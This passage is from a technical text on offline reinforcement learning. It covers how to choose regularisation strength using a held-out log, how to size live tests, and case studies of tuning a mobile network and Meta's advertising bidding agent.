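### A procedure for choosing the strength

The following steps require only a log until the last one.

1. Split the log before fitting anything. Keep all the records of one patient, user or machine in the same part, so that the evaluation data are independent of the fitting data.
2. Fit the objective on the first part and compute a short path of policies, from one close to the logging policy to one with almost no penalty. Five to ten strengths, each two or three times weaker than the last, are usually enough.
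3. For each policy, compute the effective sample size and a lower bound on its value using the second part of the log. Use a different type of estimate from the one the search maximised.
4. Move along the path from strong to weak. Stop before the effective sample size or the lower bound falls below a limit fixed in advance.
5. Run the chosen policy against the old one in a small live test.

For the five-setting example, suppose a second log of 1,000 trials has the same number of trials of each setting. Its success rates are 0.50 for A, 0.55 for B, 0.525 for C, 0.375 for D and 0.25 for E. The table shows policies along the chi-squared path fitted to the first log. The lower bound is the second log's estimate minus two standard errors, with the standard deviation of a single reward set to 0.5.

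| Temperature | Predicted value, first log | Effective sample size | Estimate, second log | Lower bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.517 | 1,000 | 0.514 | 0.482 | 0.514 |
| 0.1 | 0.523 | 940 | 0.516 | 0.483 | 0.517 |
| 0.05 | 0.530 | 796 | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.519 |
| 0.02 | 0.549 | 384 | 0.525 | 0.474 | 0.526 |
| 0.01 | 0.562 | 228 | 0.516 | 0.450 | 0.519 |
| 0.005 | 0.580 | 103 | 0.490 | 0.392 | 0.497 |
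| 0.0005 (always E) | 0.750 | 4 | 0.250 | −0.250 | 0.300 |

Suppose the rule requires an effective sample size of at least 200 and a lower bound no more than 0.01 below the logging policy's. It then selects τ = 0.02, which has a true value of 0.526. A stricter rule that allows no drop in the lower bound selects τ = 0.05, which has a true value of 0.519. The tolerance reflects how much risk the practitioner accepts. Choosing the tolerance after seeing the table would add another search over the same data.

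The highest estimate on the second log is also at τ = 0.02, but that depends on E doing badly there. E has an 8.4% chance of succeeding at least three times in its four new trials. With exactly three successes, always picking E would again have the highest estimate, 0.75. The minimum effective sample size would then stop the rule at τ = 0.01, which has a true value of 0.519.

With a margin of two standard errors, the bound for any one policy has about a 2.3% chance of being too high, and the chance that at least one of seven bounds is too high could reach 16%. Testing on a second log from the same old system also cannot detect errors outside the logged range, such as the straight line's error at x = 1.

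### How large a live test needs to be

A live test assigns new trials at random to the old policy and the new one. Each group is called an arm. To compare success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed in each arm is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real). For E's predicted 0.75 against the logging policy's 0.514, the formula gives 62 trials per arm. Common adjustments for small samples raise this to between 65 and 73, so about 70 would be enough.

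If E's true rate is 0.30, giving it 70 trials would produce about 15 fewer successes than the old policy. Stopping the test after 20 trials of E if fewer than 12 have succeeded would reduce this loss. This rule would stop the test 99.5% of the time if the true rate is 0.30, and 4% of the time if it is 0.75. Under the old policy, collecting 70 trials of E would take about 17,500 trials in total.

Smaller improvements take much larger tests to detect. Always picking B is 0.036 better than the logging policy, and detecting that difference takes about 3,000 trials per arm. The policy at τ = 0.02 is 0.012 better, which takes about 28,000 trials per arm to detect. A small live test can therefore show that a policy was badly overestimated, but it cannot confirm the modest gains that strong regularisation usually allows.

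Companies with heavy traffic can test the strength of regularisation on live users. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) describes a 2019 YouTube experiment on a system that suggested candidate videos. Raising the cap on importance weights from e³ (about 20) to e⁵ (about 148) reduced watch time by 0.52%. Rawat also describes Facebook's Horizon platform. Engineers there screen policies with several offline estimates, then release them to a fraction of traffic and retrain them daily. In live comparisons, the new policy typically matched the old system at first and improved as it generated its own data.

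### Choosing among several policies with live trials

Live trials can also help when offline estimates rank the candidates badly. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained 16 policies on each of 16 simulated-robot datasets, using four algorithms with four configurations each. They compared several ways of using a fixed number of live steps. In the table, a score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches the best policy obtainable by fine-tuning the candidates within that number of steps.

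| Way of choosing | 160,000 live steps | 320,000 live steps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest offline estimate | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Highest offline estimate, then fine-tuning | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Equal live evaluation of all 16 | 78.5 | 75.1 |
| Best of the 16, if known in advance | 79.0 | 75.3 |
| Adaptive selection and fine-tuning | 85.0 | 82.6 |

Some scores fall with the larger budget because more fine-tuning raises the performance needed to score 100. With the smaller budget, evaluating the policies equally gave each one 10,000 steps, or at least ten episodes, which was enough to find a policy almost as good as the best of the 16. Most of the improvement therefore came from measuring the candidates, and a smaller part came from the adaptive method.

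The adaptive method alternates between 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and 10,000 steps of evaluation. After each round, it forecasts how much the policy might still improve, takes the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and continues with the policy for which this figure is highest. Using a high percentile is reasonable because the next round corrects a forecast that was too high. Fine-tuning alone was less reliable. On one expert-heavy log for a walking robot, it cut the score of the policy with the highest offline estimate from 22.7 to 6.1.

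*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) shows with a small example why the remaining budget matters. Each round of fine-tuning uses one of two configurations, and only the best policy found in three rounds counts. The safe configuration produces a policy worth 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. The risky one produces a policy worth 3 or 2 with probability 0.1 each and otherwise 0. The best plan is to try the risky one first and, if it fails, switch to the safe one, because two rounds still remain to get a 1. Once the safe configuration has produced a 1, only the risky one can improve on it. This reasoning suits a simulator or a harmless trial, where a failed policy only wastes time.

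A system can also switch between several policies. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that chooses one of five candidate policies at each step, based on the current state. In 12 new task settings, it always used more than one candidate during a run.

### When to collect data instead

More data on E would remove the uncertainty, whereas regularisation only limits the error it causes. Suppose, as before, that E's true rate is either 0.30 or 0.75, and that the alternative is B, with a rate of 0.55. Switching to E permanently is worthwhile only if the chance that E is good exceeds 56%. Testing E for 70 trials first loses at most about 18 successes compared with using B. If 1,000 further trials will follow, the test is worthwhile once the chance that E is good exceeds about 9%. With 100,000 further trials, a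 chance of about 0.1% is enough.

Collecting data in the poorly covered region is better when trials are cheap and reasonably safe, the same choice will be made many times, and the possible gain is large. Regularisation is better when a single bad trial could cause serious harm or when there are too many untested settings to try. A practitioner can also combine them by deploying a regularised policy and reserving a small share of trials for planned experiments. In the YouTube case, training on data that included random exploration on 5% of traffic raised watch time by 0.07%.

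Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimism has a hidden drawback when learning continues after deployment. If offline training gives an action almost no probability, the deployed policy rarely tries it, so a good action may go undiscovered. They recommend keeping uncertain but promising actions available and giving the policy a way to respond to new evidence. The argument applies only if the policy can learn from its mistakes after deployment, because a fixed policy would keep choosing the actions that turn out to be bad.

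### A mobile network tuned from nine days of logs

Suau and colleagues studied a 4G network with 1,030 base stations and 2,945 cells. The operator changed the 14 parameters once a day, between midnight and 2 a.m., and recorded performance every hour. The researchers, most of them at Huawei, wanted to choose new settings for each cell every hour to raise the average data rate per user. They ignored the effect of each choice on later hours, which made the problem easier to solve but may have introduced errors.

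One of several safeguards was to create an artificial example for each logged one. Each artificial example had random parameters and was given the average data rate of the ten real examples most similar to it. This prevents the model from following a trend without limit. In the straight-line example, a setting of x = 1 would take its value from trials near x = 0.4, giving about 0.96 instead of the line's 1.92. The true value is 0, so the error would be halved but still large.

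They then trained several neural networks on resampled versions of the log and maximised the average prediction minus β times the standard deviation between networks, where β is the penalty weight, not the logging policy. As they raised β, the search moved to settings where the networks' predictions differed less, but the predicted gain shrank. As with any penalty, the predicted gain does not show which β is right. The artificial examples may also weaken the penalty, since networks that learn the same invented values for untested settings will tend to make similar predictions there.

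Climbing the model from random starting points was slow, so they also trained a policy with clipped importance weights to suggest where to start. On its own, this policy was predicted to improve only slightly on the old settings. Starting the climb from its suggestions gave about the same predicted data rate as starting from random points, but took less time.

Suau and colleagues evaluated the new settings on 10,000 held-out examples, using a second group of five networks that had played no part in the search. These networks predicted that the new settings would outperform the old ones. Using separate networks reduces the bias from choosing settings whose predicted results were too high by chance. But both groups had the same design and learned from the same operator's choices, so they could share errors about untested settings. The 2021 paper reports only predicted gains, and the live evaluation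 was still to come.

### Meta's advertising bidding agent

Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, tuned an agent that bids in advertising auctions on behalf of advertisers with fixed budgets. They kept Meta's existing bidding formula and learned only new values for its couple of dozen parameters, so the deployed system was as easy to explain as before. During training, they used neural networks to estimate values and vary the bids, then discarded the networks.

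To collect data, they multiplied each bid by a random factor, usually within about 5% of 1 and never more than 50% away from it. This lowered performance on the affected traffic by about 0.5%, close to the largest loss the company would accept for two weeks. The log covered about 200,000 week-long campaigns and 1.2 billion bidding decisions. It was much better suited to offline learning than an ordinary production log because the logging probabilities were known and the bids were deliberately varied around their old values.

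They trained the agent with conservative Q-learning and made four changes to the algorithm. Good bids can differ by several orders of magnitude between campaigns, so they applied the penalty only to bids within 50% of the old formula's bid. They estimated the value of the old system's typical bids by sampling from its known policy, which gave less noisy results than using the logged bids alone. They removed the entropy term, which they considered useful only for online exploration. They also trained the value network for 300,000 steps before changing the policy, so that the search started from reasonable estimates.

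To choose the penalty weight, they used an internal simulator with 100 types of campaign. They generated about 400,000 simulated campaigns, trained an agent at each weight and tested it repeatedly on 1,000 new campaigns. With small weights, performance changed abruptly during training. A weight of 1.0 kept the policy almost unchanged. At 0.1, the gain stayed above 0.5% after 400,000 training steps. They needed this stability because they could not reliably choose when to stop training on the real log.

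They trained on the production log with a weight of 0.1 and ran two week-long live tests, each covering about 50 billion impressions (individual showings of an advertisement). The first compared the new parameters with the old ones before launch. The second repeated the comparison after launch, with the old parameters as the test version.

| Live test | Gain in main performance measure | 95% interval |
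|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 0.17% | 0.05% to 0.30% |
| After launch | 0.16% | 0.03% to 0.27% |

The agreement between the tests is good evidence that the improvement was real, although it was about a third as large as the gain in the simulator. A gain of this size can still make up for the losses from exploration quickly. If the noisy bids had affected 5% of traffic, for example, the new policy would have recovered the loss in about two days.

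Test slots were scarce, and Korenkevych and colleagues tried only the final model in the live tests. The tests therefore do not show that 0.1 was the best penalty weight, and they do not isolate the effect of removing the entropy term. The penalty weight is measured in the same units as the return, so a weight chosen for one-day simulated campaigns may act more or less strongly on week-long real ones. In a 2026 review of reinforcement learning in the field that includes this agent, Rawat notes that such deployments are rare and few are adequately documented.
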